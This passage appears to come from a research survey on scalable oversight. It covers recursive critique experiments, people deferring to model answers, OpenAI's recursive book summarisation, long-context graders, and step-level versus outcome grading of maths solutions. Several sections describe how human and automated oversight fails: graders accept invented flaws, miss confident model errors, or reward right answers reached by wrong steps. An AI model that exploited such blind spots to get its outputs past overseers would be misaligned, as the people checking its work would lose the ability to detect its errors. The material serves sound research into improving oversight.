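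They tested this on multiple-choice questions with 32 graduates, most of them full-time data annotators. At the first level, a participant reads two answers to a question, writes a critique comparing them and gives a final answer. At the second level, another participant also reads two of these critiques before answering, and at the third level, a participant reads two critiques of critiques as well. In one set of experiments, people wrote all the earlier material. In the other, a smaller or larger version of the Qwen2.5 language model wrote it, and the models generally did better than the participants on the questions used. The table gives the participants' accuracy and their average time per question.

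| Questions, and who wrote the earlier material | Answering alone | Judging answers | Judging critiques | Judging critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading, people | 49%, 18 min | 58%, 17 min | 61%, 16 min | 67%, 14 min |
| School mathematics, people | 66%, 15 min | 83%, 15 min | 91%, 15 min | 94%, 14 min |
| Chinese reading, people | 72%, 18 min | 79%, 14 min | 84%, 10 min | – |
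| Figure puzzles, people | 65%, 17 min | 75%, 16 min | 80%, 15 min | – |
| Civil service test, people | 70%, 16 min | 84%, 15 min | 86%, 13 min | – |
| Harder mathematics, smaller model | 44%, 23 min | 53%, 23 min | 56%, 24 min | 55%, 17 min |
| Harder mathematics, larger model | 44%, 23 min | 69%, 25 min | 70%, 21 min | 66%, 23 min |
| Harder English, smaller model | 34%, 22 min | 59%, 18 min | 67%, 18 min | 64%, 17 min |
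| Harder English, larger model | 34%, 22 min | 67%, 17 min | 64%, 15 min | 72%, 17 min |

When people wrote everything, accuracy rose at every level and time mostly fell, but each level also uses the work of earlier participants. One judgement of two critiques takes about as much labour as five separate answers, so Wen, Lou and colleagues compared it with majority votes that took the same total effort. Accuracy from judging critiques was 0 to 4 percentage points higher than from the best of these votes, a difference of fewer than three of the 64 questions per task. Most of the improvement in the table could therefore come from the extra labour.

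With model-written material, nearly all the gain in accuracy came from the first step, when participants saw two of the model's answers. Judging critiques added at most 8 points and in one case lowered accuracy. The third level lowered accuracy in three of four cases. These changes are small enough to be partly due to chance, but they give no reason to expect steady gains from further levels.

Models did worse when they played every role. Their critiques seldom improved on their first answers. When both answers were wrong, Qwen2.5 14B found the right one in 1.1% of cases and Gemma2 9B in 13.6%. At the third level, after two wrong critiques of critiques, these figures were 1.3% and 2.7%. When one input was right and the other wrong, the models did little better than chance at picking the right one. These were small models by current standards, and stronger ones may do better. But a chain of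 critics is useful only if a later critic can disagree with earlier ones that share a mistake.

### Prior beliefs and deference

People also find it hard to disagree with a model that is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues studied this in *Confirmation bias* (2025), using two-answer questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. The model was correct on 75% of the questions, and participants knew only that it was right most of the time but not always.

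In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions before and after a conversation with a GPT-3.5 model. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by always copying the model's usual answer. They showed some discernment, since a participant who began undecided would typically have ended up giving the model's answer an 82% probability when it was right and 69% when it was wrong.

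Participants in the second study had much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes per question for online research. All of them first read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research. The guided group got 73% right and the other group 74%. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggested research questions likely to be useful. Another ten people, who worked without AI help, also averaged 73%, and the best two of them outperformed all 106 freelancers.

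After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, so someone who looks up four words of a Lojban translation and finds them correct may feel surer of the whole translation, even though the fifth word is wrong.

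This may also explain a more encouraging result from 2022, when Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people talking to a model answered difficult questions better than either could alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did worse on factual questions when they talked to the model for longer. The participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, which works only as long as people know things the model doesn't.

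### When help makes people catch fewer errors

Any method that ends with a person checking a model's claim depends on how often the person is right when the model is wrong. Overall accuracy can hide this. If the model is right with probability $p$, the person's accuracy is

$$p \, q_1 + (1-p) \, q_0$$

where $q_1$ is their accuracy when the model is right and $q_0$ their accuracy when it is wrong. Help that makes people agree with the model more raises $q_1$ and lowers $q_0$.

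Three experiments measured both. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind asked people to check sentences written by its Gemini models for factual errors, with different kinds of help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) showed people a model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where the model was unsure. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as detecting deception and unsafe plans. Participants saw either three candidate answers or the task split into parts, most of which the model had already filled in.

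| Help given | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and quoted evidence (Jain and colleagues) | 71% → 79% | 62% → 64%, not significant |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts (Jain and colleagues) | 71% → 86% | Significantly lower |
| Two candidate answers (Xu and colleagues) | Up 17 points | Up 5 points, not significant |
| Three candidate answers (Shi and colleagues) | Up 7 points | 37% → 21% |
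| Task split into parts (Shi and colleagues) | Up 12 points | 36% → 22% |

In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, overall accuracy with three candidate answers fell only slightly, from 62.5% to 61.7%. If the model were right 95% of the time, and people judged its correct and incorrect outputs as accurately as they did in the experiment, help would raise overall accuracy from about 74% to 80%. But people would catch only about 10 of the 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, instead of 18. People who defer to the model score higher overall as it improves, so their deference becomes easier to mistake for good oversight.

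Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison does not establish that the help caused the difference. On some tasks, the assistant also lacked the web search that the comparison model had. Still, the fall is large and similar for both kinds of help. Splitting the task did not protect people's independence, probably because they mostly reviewed the model's partial answers instead of giving their own.

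Most of these aids suggested answers, whereas a critic suggests flaws, so someone who defers to it will accept invented flaws and assume that an output without critiques is sound. A shared critique may also make graders agree without making them more accurate. In a feasibility study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who rated a conference paper from the same AI-written critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With one paper and four raters, this could be chance.

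### Keeping the person's judgement independent

The best-supported remedy is to show people evidence and withhold the model's verdict. Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help, and only this one improved people's accuracy when the model was right without reducing it when the model was wrong. The benefit disappeared as people gained practice, though, and by then help that included verdicts had become harmful. A critic model could withhold its verdict by quoting the relevant passage and a source, and leaving the person to decide whether they conflict.

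Another proposal, from Shi and colleagues, is to have people record their own judgement before they see the model's. Participants in both of Recchia and colleagues' studies did this and still deferred to the model. An initial guess probably does little to protect someone who knows almost nothing about the subject. Showing arguments for both answers, a simple form of debate, worked better in the first study, where it improved accuracy on questions the model got wrong, although not overall.

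Developers can also send people only the cases where the model's confidence is low. Jain and colleagues gave people 280 such sentences out of 1,918 and let the model decide the rest. Accuracy was 87.7% for the model alone, 89.3% with people's help, and 91.3% when people also saw the evidence. The method works only if the model's confidence tracks its accuracy. Shi and colleagues found that, across 260 combinations of tasks and methods, even the best routing rule averaged 0.3 points below the better of the person and the model. People also never see the errors the model makes with high confidence, because the method doesn't send them those cases.

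Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing any oversight method with showing people only the model's answer. A developer could also mix outputs with known flaws, and critiques alleging flaws that don't exist, into the graders' ordinary work. Counting how many of each the graders catch would measure their deference directly, but only for the kinds of flaw that someone thought to insert.

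## Splitting a long text: the book summarisation experiment

Critiques help people grade work they have time to read, but OpenAI's labellers needed more than 12 hours on average to read a novel. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a model to summarise whole novels using judgements from people who read only short pieces of text. Their experiment is the most complete early test of split grading with human labellers.

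### From passages to a whole book

The model was a version of GPT-3 with a context window of 2,048 tokens, the most text it could take in at once. The training books, mostly fiction, averaged more than 100,000 words. A fixed program therefore cut each book into short passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary was left.

| Level | What the model reads | Longest summary allowed | Number per book |
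|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf task | About 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens | About 200 |
| First composition | 10–13 leaf summaries | 192 tokens | About 20 |
| Second composition | Up to 8 summaries from the level below | 384 tokens | About 3 |
| Final composition | The remaining summaries | 384 tokens | 1 |

The figure of three second-level compositions is calculated from the group sizes. The tree has this shape because of the context window. Thirteen leaf summaries of 128 tokens each, plus a 192-token answer, total 1,856 tokens, which nearly fills the window.

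A passage from the middle of a book makes little sense on its own, so the model also received summaries of what came before, as many as would fit in its context window. When summarising pages 5 and 6, for example, it would read those two pages and the summaries of pages 1 to 4. Giving it the earlier text instead worked less well, because it took up too much of the window.

Wu and colleagues consider the experiment a form of recursive reward modelling if the lower-level summaries are meant to help people grade the higher-level ones. But the policy also had to use those summaries to write the higher-level ones, so unlike the 2018 proposal, the experiment split up the task as well as its evaluation.

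### The training loop and the direct-input rule

Training repeated four steps:

1. The best model so far summarises a book, level by level, to produce the inputs for every task in the tree.
2. The researchers sample one task from the tree.
3. A labeller reads the input to that task. They either write a summary of it or choose the better of two summaries by the model.
4. The researchers train the model to imitate the labellers' summaries. They use the comparisons for RLHF in the usual way.

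One model learned the tasks at every level, which worked better than training separate models for leaf and composition tasks. Labellers judged summaries on accuracy, coherence and coverage of the important information. At higher levels, they also looked for abstraction, which meant describing larger themes instead of listing events. They judged quality relative to length, so a 100-token summary could beat a 200-token one if it used its space better.

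Labellers had to judge each summary only against its direct input, which was the passage for a leaf task and the set of lower-level summaries for a composition task. They had to disregard whether those lower-level summaries matched the book. Wu and colleagues would have preferred labellers to judge each summary against the whole stretch of the book it covered, with the lower-level summaries as an aid and the option to consult the original when something was confusing or contradictory. The researchers chose the simpler rule because the model's context window was short, and because the alternative would have complicated their software and made the labellers' job harder.

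Each round of training also changes the summaries that the model writes at the bottom of the tree, and so changes the inputs to every task above. Early in training, many of those inputs were too poor to be worth a labeller's time, so the researchers began with only the first 10 to 13 passages of each book. They then added the task that combines their summaries, and later sampled from the whole tree, moving to each new stage when the summaries looked good enough. Further training on leaf tasks generally also improved the ratings of the first-level compositions.

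### Quality on 40 new books

For the final test, the researchers chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labellers read each book in full and wrote a summary. They then rated the models' summaries, and each other's, from 1 to 7. These ratings are strong evidence because people who knew the whole book were judging a model trained on people's local judgements. The labellers agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model summaries was better.

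The best model, with 175 billion parameters, received a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%. Human summaries sometimes received these scores too, but the model's summaries were significantly worse on average. They contained much of the important information but often read like a list of events. Whole-book summaries also received clearly lower ratings than the model's work on any single level of the tree. A summary that is faithful to its direct input can still repeat all the errors in that input.

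Reinforcement learning clearly beat imitation at 175 billion parameters, but the improvement was smaller at 6 billion. The imitation models had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers reported each one at the sampling setting that did best on the test books, but the reinforcement learning models had trained on considerably more human data. A separate experiment with the smaller model, on leaf tasks only, gave both methods the same number of labels. Training on 5,000 human summaries and 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as imitating 10,000 human summaries. With twice as many labels of each kind, the version that used comparisons was significantly better.

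### Where the saving in human time comes from

Labellers spent about 2.5 minutes reading a leaf passage, another 4 minutes writing a summary and 1.5 minutes comparing two summaries. They usually made three comparisons per passage, which spread the reading time and brought the average down to 1.8 minutes per comparison. The three comparisons usually involved the same three summaries, so they were not fully independent, since a labeller who prefers A to B and B to C can be expected to prefer A to C.

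At these speeds, writing 10,000 summaries and making 10,000 comparisons takes about 1,400 hours, while writing 20,000 summaries takes about 2,200. In the leaf experiment, the version trained on comparisons was better and needed roughly a third less human time.

It is tempting to conclude that splitting a book makes it quicker for people to summarise. In fact, doing the whole tree by hand would take longer:

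| Work on one book | Calculation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Read the book and summarise it directly | Over 12 hours + over 1 hour | Over 13 hours |
| Write all the leaf summaries | 200 × 6.5 minutes | 21.7 hours |
| Write the first-level compositions | 20 × about 12.5 minutes | 4.2 hours |
| Total for the two lower levels of the tree | 21.7 + 4.2 hours | About 26 hours |

The few tasks at the top would add less than an hour. Most of the extra time goes into writing 200 short summaries instead of one. Reading the 200 passages, at 2.5 minutes each, takes only a little over 8 hours.

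Labelling takes less time because a labeller works on only one sampled task from the tree, and the model supplies everything below it. In the 13 hours needed to read and summarise one book, a labeller could write 120 leaf summaries or make more than 400 leaf comparisons, drawn from many books. Wu and colleagues estimate that a whole-book summary takes over 50 times as long as a single task from the tree. Their largest training set contained about 100,000 human summaries and comparisons. In the same time, labellers could have summarised at most 2,000 whole books.

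The 50-to-1 ratio assumes that every whole-book label requires a fresh reading, but someone who has just finished a novel can grade many summaries of it, as the labellers did in the final test. If each comparison took five minutes, 60 of them would add five hours to the 12 hours of reading, an average of 17 minutes per comparison. That is about nine times as long as a leaf comparison. However, the reward model would probably learn less from 60 comparisons about one book than from 60 spread over many books.

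### Training on the opening pages, and on the whole tree

The use of labellers' time was even more efficient than these figures suggest. Reinforcement learning for one version of the model used only the "first subtree", meaning the first 10 to 13 passages of each book and the task that combines them. This is about 6% of an average book. That version summarised whole books about as well as one trained on tasks from the full tree.

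Automatic tests gave similar results. On BookSum, a collection of books with human summaries, the first-subtree model's summaries shared slightly more words with the human ones, while the full-tree model's scored slightly higher on a measure of similarity in meaning. On NarrativeQA, which tests whether a summary contains the answers to questions about a story, the first-subtree model scored slightly higher.

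The result suggests that people may not need to grade every level of a tree, but the levels in this tree were unusually similar. Every task was to shorten a page or two of text, which the researchers considered a convenient property of the design. The model had to handle later parts of the plot and summaries of summaries, but never a new kind of work. A report on climate policy, another example they mention, would need subtasks as different as estimating the effect of food waste and explaining how countries could coordinate.

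Training on the full tree should at least have helped with the compositions near the top, which the first-subtree model had never practised. Instead, the last and most heavily trained 175-billion-parameter model was noticeably worse than the one before it. The researchers had already seen the decline in ratings of single tasks, and they included the model in the final test for completeness. They discuss four possible causes:

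- **Too little tuning.** Training runs were expensive, so the researchers barely adjusted the settings of the largest models.
- **Poor inputs and noisy labels.** Summaries get worse towards the top of the tree, and labellers agreed with one another less when the input was less coherent. Training on high-level tasks too early would therefore give a weaker signal.
- **The wrong mix of tasks.** Only about a third of the tasks in full-tree reinforcement learning were leaf tasks, although leaves make up around nine tenths of a real tree. The best full-tree model had indeed become worse at the lower levels and better at the higher ones.
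- **A worse starting point.** The imitation model or the reward model might have deteriorated.

The researchers doubted the last two explanations. The wrong mix of tasks was a somewhat unlikely cause because the final model had lower ratings at every level, though poor leaf summaries could have hidden an improvement higher up. The imitation and reward models had not become significantly worse on low-level tasks. The reward model might still have failed on the new outputs that the policy produced during training, but the researchers suspected that the main problem lay elsewhere in the reinforcement learning.

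They also say that most of their explanations do not account for why *more* data made the model worse, and that they could not rule out a software bug or chance variation between runs. A single bad run is weak evidence that training on high-level tasks is harmful. The fall in agreement is more worrying for recursive methods in general, because human judgements made with the help of earlier models become less reliable when those models' work is poor.

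### What a local judgement misses

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the passage alone does not. The model wrote that the request was for "her hand in marriage".

Under the direct-input rule, labellers can end up preferring a summary that repeats such a misreading. A labeller at the next level reads a dozen summaries, one of which reports a marriage proposal. A proposal is an important event, so under the coverage criterion the labeller should prefer a summary that mentions it. Every later labeller would have the same reason to keep it. Someone could trace the claim back down the tree to the original passage, which Wu and colleagues list as an advantage of their method. But the labellers' instructions gave them no reason to do this, and the passage alone might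 not have settled the question.

Some information is lost even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose one character slowly comes to resent another, and the only signs are a cold remark or an unanswered letter in each of 60 passages. The instructions generally penalised minor details, so 60 labellers would each be right to prefer a summary that left out the remark or letter. The resentment may be the main theme of the novel, but the labeller at the top would see no trace of it. An early clue in a mystery novel can be lost in the same way.

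More careful labelling would not help with these cases, since each judgement is correct for the text the labeller sees. The researchers' reinforcement learning setup would not help either, because it treated each task as a separate episode and passed no reward between levels. The model therefore got no extra reward when a leaf summary made a better book summary possible.

The flaws the labellers listed fit this account. They most often complained that the model confused characters and attributed actions to the wrong person. It also missed the essence of many books. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. The model also handled flashbacks and scene changes poorly. GPT-3 would probably have made some of these mistakes with any training method, so the list does not show how much harm the splitting did.

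The six non-fiction books among the 40 ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th by average rating of the models' summaries. This may be because a chapter of history or argument often makes more sense on its own than a chapter of a novel does. Six books are too few to establish this, but a task whose parts stand alone should lose less when people grade the parts separately.

### What longer context windows change

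The short context window was a major reason for both the tree and the direct-input rule, and that constraint has largely gone. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists the window of that Anthropic model, released in November 2026, as 1 million tokens, almost 500 times that of the GPT-3 models. At its price of $8 per million input tokens, reading a 120,000-token novel costs about a dollar. A current model can therefore read the whole dance before it summarises the request for a hand.

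A model may use a book poorly even when the whole text fits in its context window. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models' summaries of 150 novels with the human-written plot summaries on Wikipedia. When the models had the full text, their summaries skipped 27% of chapters on average, compared with 22% for the human summaries, though GPT 5.4 skipped fewer than people did. Most of the models gave too much weight to endings, and having the full text made this worse. The 2021 model instead favoured earlier material.

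Models can also do well on tests of well-known books by relying on memory. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared summaries that two models wrote from a book's full text with summaries they wrote from memory. The summaries from the full text usually scored higher, but those from memory often did better for *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and some other famous works. Models judged the summaries, so the exact rankings are uncertain. Still, the result supports the choice of new books for the 2021 test. Even in that test, a summary of a prequel to *The Hunger Games* included characters who appear only in the original trilogy.

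Model summaries still fall short of human ones, but in a different way. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, asked people to compare human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The texts ranged from very long Chinese fiction to European law. People ranked the human summary higher in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model and the material. Human summaries were more informative and more faithful to the source, but GPT-5.4 and Claude wrote more coherently. In 2021, a labeller could tell from the disjointed prose that something was wrong, but someone who hasn't read the book can't tell from a fluent summary that it omits an important event.

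Wu and colleagues suggested that a model could learn to split a text instead of relying on a fixed program. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) tested a version of this idea. Their system keeps the text outside the model's context window. The model writes code to inspect parts of the text and sends chosen parts to copies of itself or to a smaller model. In one test, the answer depended on comparing nearly every pair of entries in a 32,000-token list. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 when it read the list directly, although the list took up only about an eighth of its window. With the recursive system, it scored 58. Tracing a theme spread thinly over a novel is a similar problem, because the evidence lies in connections between many small details. But the study did not test novels, and no person graded the intermediate steps.

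### Who can grade a long text now

Having people evaluate book summaries is still slow and expensive. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) cites annotation costs of $200 to $250 per book, for about 10 hours of work on top of reading the book. The obvious alternative is to have a model read the whole book and grade the summary.

Reward models have struggled with this. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four models could pick the better of two answers about a document. With less than 1,000 tokens of context, most did well, and one was almost always right on simple questions. At 4,000 tokens, all four were right less than 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Automatic scores, such as word overlap with a reference answer, determined which answer counted as better, so some apparent mistakes may be reasonable disagreements. *Long-form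 RewardBench* (2026) found a related weakness when the output itself is long.

Tang and colleagues improved their reward models by creating training labels from short extracts. They picked out the parts of a document that mattered for the question and had a strong model judge the answers from those parts alone. They then trained the reward models to reach the same judgements from the full document. The average score of one small model rose from 31.3 to 43.9. Guessing would have scored 37.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40.9, so even the improved model was not a dependable grader.

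*Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (Deng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a grader can gain from reading less. Models answered questions about 16 recent novels by writing short summaries, and different judges decided whether each summary sentence was true to the book.

| Judge | What the judge read | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
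| GPT-4o, using an existing evaluation method | The whole novel | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | The relevant 4,000 tokens | 91.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | The relevant 4,000 tokens | 64.3% |
| Majority of three crowd workers | The relevant 4,000 tokens | 67.8% |

Reading only the relevant extract also cut the cost from $10.50 to $0.53. However, the experiment favours local judgement, because the researchers wrote each question from a single extract and so knew in advance where the evidence was. They could not have picked one extract for the slowly growing resentment. The crowd workers' result also shows that a short text does not make everyone a good grader. Models newer than GPT-4o may cope better with a whole novel, but to find out, a developer would need readers who know the book.

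A compromise is to keep the grading local but let labellers return to the source, as Wu and colleagues had wanted. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* tried something similar for writing summaries, and found that adding source material when combining partial summaries generally made the result more faithful, though people checked this on only one book. For grading, an assistant with a long context window could show the labeller the rest of the ballroom scene, or collect all 60 signs of resentment on a few pages. The labeller would still read a short text, but the assistant would choose it to fit the question instead of cutting the book at fixed points.

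The labeller would then depend on the assistant to find the right passages, and models have been most likely to leave out small details. In the tests by Deng and colleagues, models with the whole novel in their context window included 76% to 95% of the central points in their answers, but only 11% to 38% of the finest details. Part of the difference is because a short answer has to omit some details, but that does not explain why the models included fewer details from the middle of a book than from its beginning or end.

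## Grading a solution one step at a time

Step-level grading, also called process supervision, judges every step of a solution, while outcome grading judges only the final result. Mathematics is a natural place to try step-level grading because each step should follow from the problem and the steps before it, so a grader can judge a step without reading the later ones. A passage from a novel, by contrast, may make sense only in light of the next one.

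### A solution with one wrong step

Suppose a tank fills at 14 litres a minute for 3 minutes. It then loses 10% of its water, and someone adds 5 litres. A model calculates that the tank now holds 43.8 litres, but the correct answer is 42.8. The scores in the last column are invented for illustration.

| Step | Outcome grading | Step-level grading | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 14 × 3 = 42 | – | Correct | 0.98 |
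| 2. 10% of 42 = 4.2 | – | Correct | 0.97 |
| 3. 42 − 4.2 = 38.8 | – | Wrong | 0.05 |
| 4. 38.8 + 5 = 43.8 | Wrong | No label | 0.30 |

The addition in step 4 is correct but starts from a wrong number, so it is unclear how to label the step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, avoided this problem by using labels only up to the first mistake. This also simplified their comparison with outcome grading. For a correct solution, both methods show that every step is correct. For a wrong one, step-level grading adds only the location of the first mistake.

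The two methods can also grade the same solution differently. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues give the example of a man who goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. Their model correctly answered that he uses 12 masks in two days, but its reasoning included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day". Outcome grading accepts this solution, while step-level grading rejects it.

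### From step scores to a choice or a reward

A step-level reward model learns from such labels to predict the probability $p_t$ that step $t$ is correct, given the problem and the earlier steps. To compare whole solutions, developers usually multiply the probabilities or take the lowest one:

$$S_{\text{product}} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n \qquad\qquad S_{\text{minimum}} = \min(p_1, \dots, p_n)$$

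The solution in the table has a product of 0.014 and a minimum of 0.05, so it would rank below almost any sound solution under either rule. The rules can disagree when solutions differ in length. Ten steps at 0.95 have a product of 0.60, and two steps at 0.80 have a product of 0.64, so the short solution ranks higher by product and the long one by minimum. The choice of rule made little difference in Lightman and colleagues' test, where selecting solutions by product got 78.2% of the 500 problems right and selecting by minimum got 77.6%, a difference of three problems.

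The simplest use of the score is to choose among a model's answers, which doesn't change the model itself. The model writes many solutions to the same problem, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Alternatively, the developer adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

The scores can also be used to reward the policy after each step instead of once at the end. In a related method from Uesato and colleagues, the policy wrote 96 candidates for the next step, the reward model picked the best, and the policy continued from there until it reached an answer. They then trained the policy to imitate the resulting solutions.

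### The first two experiments

Uesato and colleagues worked at DeepMind, and Lightman and colleagues worked at OpenAI. The table compares how well their reward models chose among many solutions generated by a fixed model.

| | Uesato and colleagues | Lightman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | GSM8K, grade-school word problems | MATH, a much harder set |
| Step labels | 9,856 | About 800,000 |
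| Solutions labelled | 1,560 | About 75,000 |
| What labellers could see | A reference solution | The correct final answer |
| Correct answers, step-level grading | 85.9% | 78.2% |
| Correct answers, outcome grading | 85.2% | Slightly better than a majority vote, and clearly worse than step-level grading |

The difference in human effort was larger than the difference in the number of labels. In the 2022 study, people marked only the first major mistake in each solution, and the researchers derived every step's label from that mark. The 9,856 labels therefore came from roughly one judgement per solution. OpenAI's labellers judged the steps one by one, so they made about 500 times as many judgements.

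In the 2022 study, Uesato and colleagues also had people check the reasoning in solutions that reached the right answer. A policy trained only on final answers made at least one reasoning error in 19.8% of these solutions, compared with 11.4% for a policy trained to imitate human solutions. The two policies reached the right answer almost equally often. Using a reward model to choose among the imitating policy's solutions cut its rate of reasoning errors to 4.4% with outcome grading and 3.5% with step-level grading.

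The difference between 4.4% and 3.5% is well within the disagreement among the people who checked. Two annotators agreed 87% of the time on whether the reasoning behind a correct answer was sound, but most solutions were sound, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was this low even though only 21 of 91 candidates had passed the qualifying test for annotators. Mistakes are much harder to agree on when they leave the final answer correct than when they make it wrong.

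The outcome-trained reward model did so well because it had apparently learned to check steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels used to train it only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They caution that this may not hold in fields other than mathematics, where bad reasoning less reliably leads to a bad result.

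Lightman and colleagues also tried to get more from each label. A solution with an obvious mistake teaches the reward model little, so they mostly showed people "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which the current reward model rated highly even though the final answer was wrong. The reward model had to be wrong about at least one step in each of these solutions. To measure the benefit, they trained smaller reward models on labels from their large one instead of from people. Choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing them at random.

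This saving depends on knowing the correct answers in advance. Without an answer key, a developer can find convincing solutions but can't tell which of them are wrong. The figure also comes from simulated labelling, because repeating the human data collection would have cost too much. Retraining the model that selected the solutions should have helped further, but it made the process unstable for reasons the researchers could not find.

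Both teams also tested their models on unfamiliar problems. Lightman and colleagues used 234 questions from recent American school exams and mathematics competitions. Selecting answers by step-level grading gave the right one for 72.9% of questions, compared with 63.8% for outcome grading and 61.3% for a majority vote. The advantage held in calculus, chemistry and physics, but was only about four percentage points in competition mathematics. Uesato and colleagues moved from word problems to pre-algebra, where all their models got 60% to 70% of the answers wrong and the type of supervision made no noticeable difference.

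### Why the two studies disagreed about final answers

The 2022 study concluded that outcome grading gives similar final answers with less labelling, while the 2023 study concluded that step-level grading gives better ones. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to scale. In their simulated experiments, step-level grading did better at every dataset size when both methods used the same solutions. But a small amount of step-level grading did about as well as a large amount of outcome grading, which is the comparison the 2022 study made. Its outcome-trained reward model learned from 96 automatically graded solutions for each of about 7,000 problems, nearly 700,000 in total, compared with 1,560 solutions with step labels.

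The design of the 2022 study also made a tie more likely. Uesato and colleagues had so few step labels that they started the step-level reward model from the parameters of the outcome-trained one, which already checked steps. The step-level model was therefore a lightly adjusted version of the model it was compared with.

The harder problems probably mattered as well. Most attempts at a hard problem contain a mistake somewhere, so a reward model gets little information from a label saying that another one failed. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) later tested both methods on both sets of problems. With solutions from the Llama 2 70B model, step-level grading beat outcome grading by 1.4 points on GSM8K and 4.1 on MATH, and the pattern was the same with two other models. The step labels came from a program, though, so these results support the explanation but don't replicate either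 experiment.

Lightman and colleagues (2023) trained reward models but did not use them to train a policy, which they left as a natural next step. Labellers in both studies could see the correct answer, so neither study tested whether people can grade the steps of a solution they could not otherwise check.

### Step labels made without people

Wang and colleagues replaced the labellers with a model. To label a step, they had the model continue the solution from that step several times and counted how many attempts reached the known answer. The label is either the share of attempts that succeeded (a "soft" label) or 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise (a "hard" label).

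In the tank example, suppose that seven of eight attempts succeed from the end of step 2, and one of eight succeeds from the end of step 3. In that one attempt, the model notices the bad subtraction and corrects it. The soft labels are 0.875 for step 2 and 0.125 for step 3. Both hard labels are 1, so the hard method marks step 3 as good despite its error.

This method measures how likely a particular model is to reach the right answer from a given step, whereas a person who labels the step judges whether it is valid. A valid step can therefore get a label of 0 if the rest of the problem is too hard for the model, and an invalid step can get a 1 if the model recovers or the mistake doesn't affect the answer. Unlike the step's validity, the label also depends on which model writes the continuations. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) separates the two judgements by training one model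 to assess whether a step is correct and another to assess whether it is worth continuing from.

On easy problems, the two kinds of label mostly agree. Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps from GSM8K solutions by hand, and with four continuations per step, the hard labels matched the hand labels on 86% of the steps. More continuations made the match worse, because they gave the model more chances to recover from a bad step. Rewarding a small model step by step with these labels raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% for an outcome reward. On MATH, its accuracy rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% for an outcome reward.

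The results were different for finding mistakes in harder problems. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Alibaba compared three sources of labels. They tested the resulting reward models on choosing the best of eight solutions and on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step. A model scores well on ProcessBench only if it both locates mistakes and accepts correct solutions.

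| Source of step labels | Training samples | Correct answers, best of eight | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model's judgement | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (the OpenAI data) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Human labels were the best of the three for finding mistakes and the worst for choosing answers, although a majority vote beat all three at choosing, with 66.2%. This happened because the solutions often reached the right answer through a wrong step. A reward model that misses the wrong step gets credit for choosing the right answer, while one that detects it may lose credit. In ProcessBench solutions of this kind, a reward model trained on the labels from Wang and colleagues found the mistake in an average of 3.8% of cases, compared with 38.2% for one trained on human labels. Someone who tests a step-level grader only by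 the answers it selects can therefore end up with one that grades outcomes instead of steps.

The meaning of the labels also affects how to combine the scores. If each score predicts eventual success, multiplying them counts the same risk again at every step. Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score worked better than the product or the minimum for reward models trained on continuations, but worse for those trained on judgements by people or a language model.

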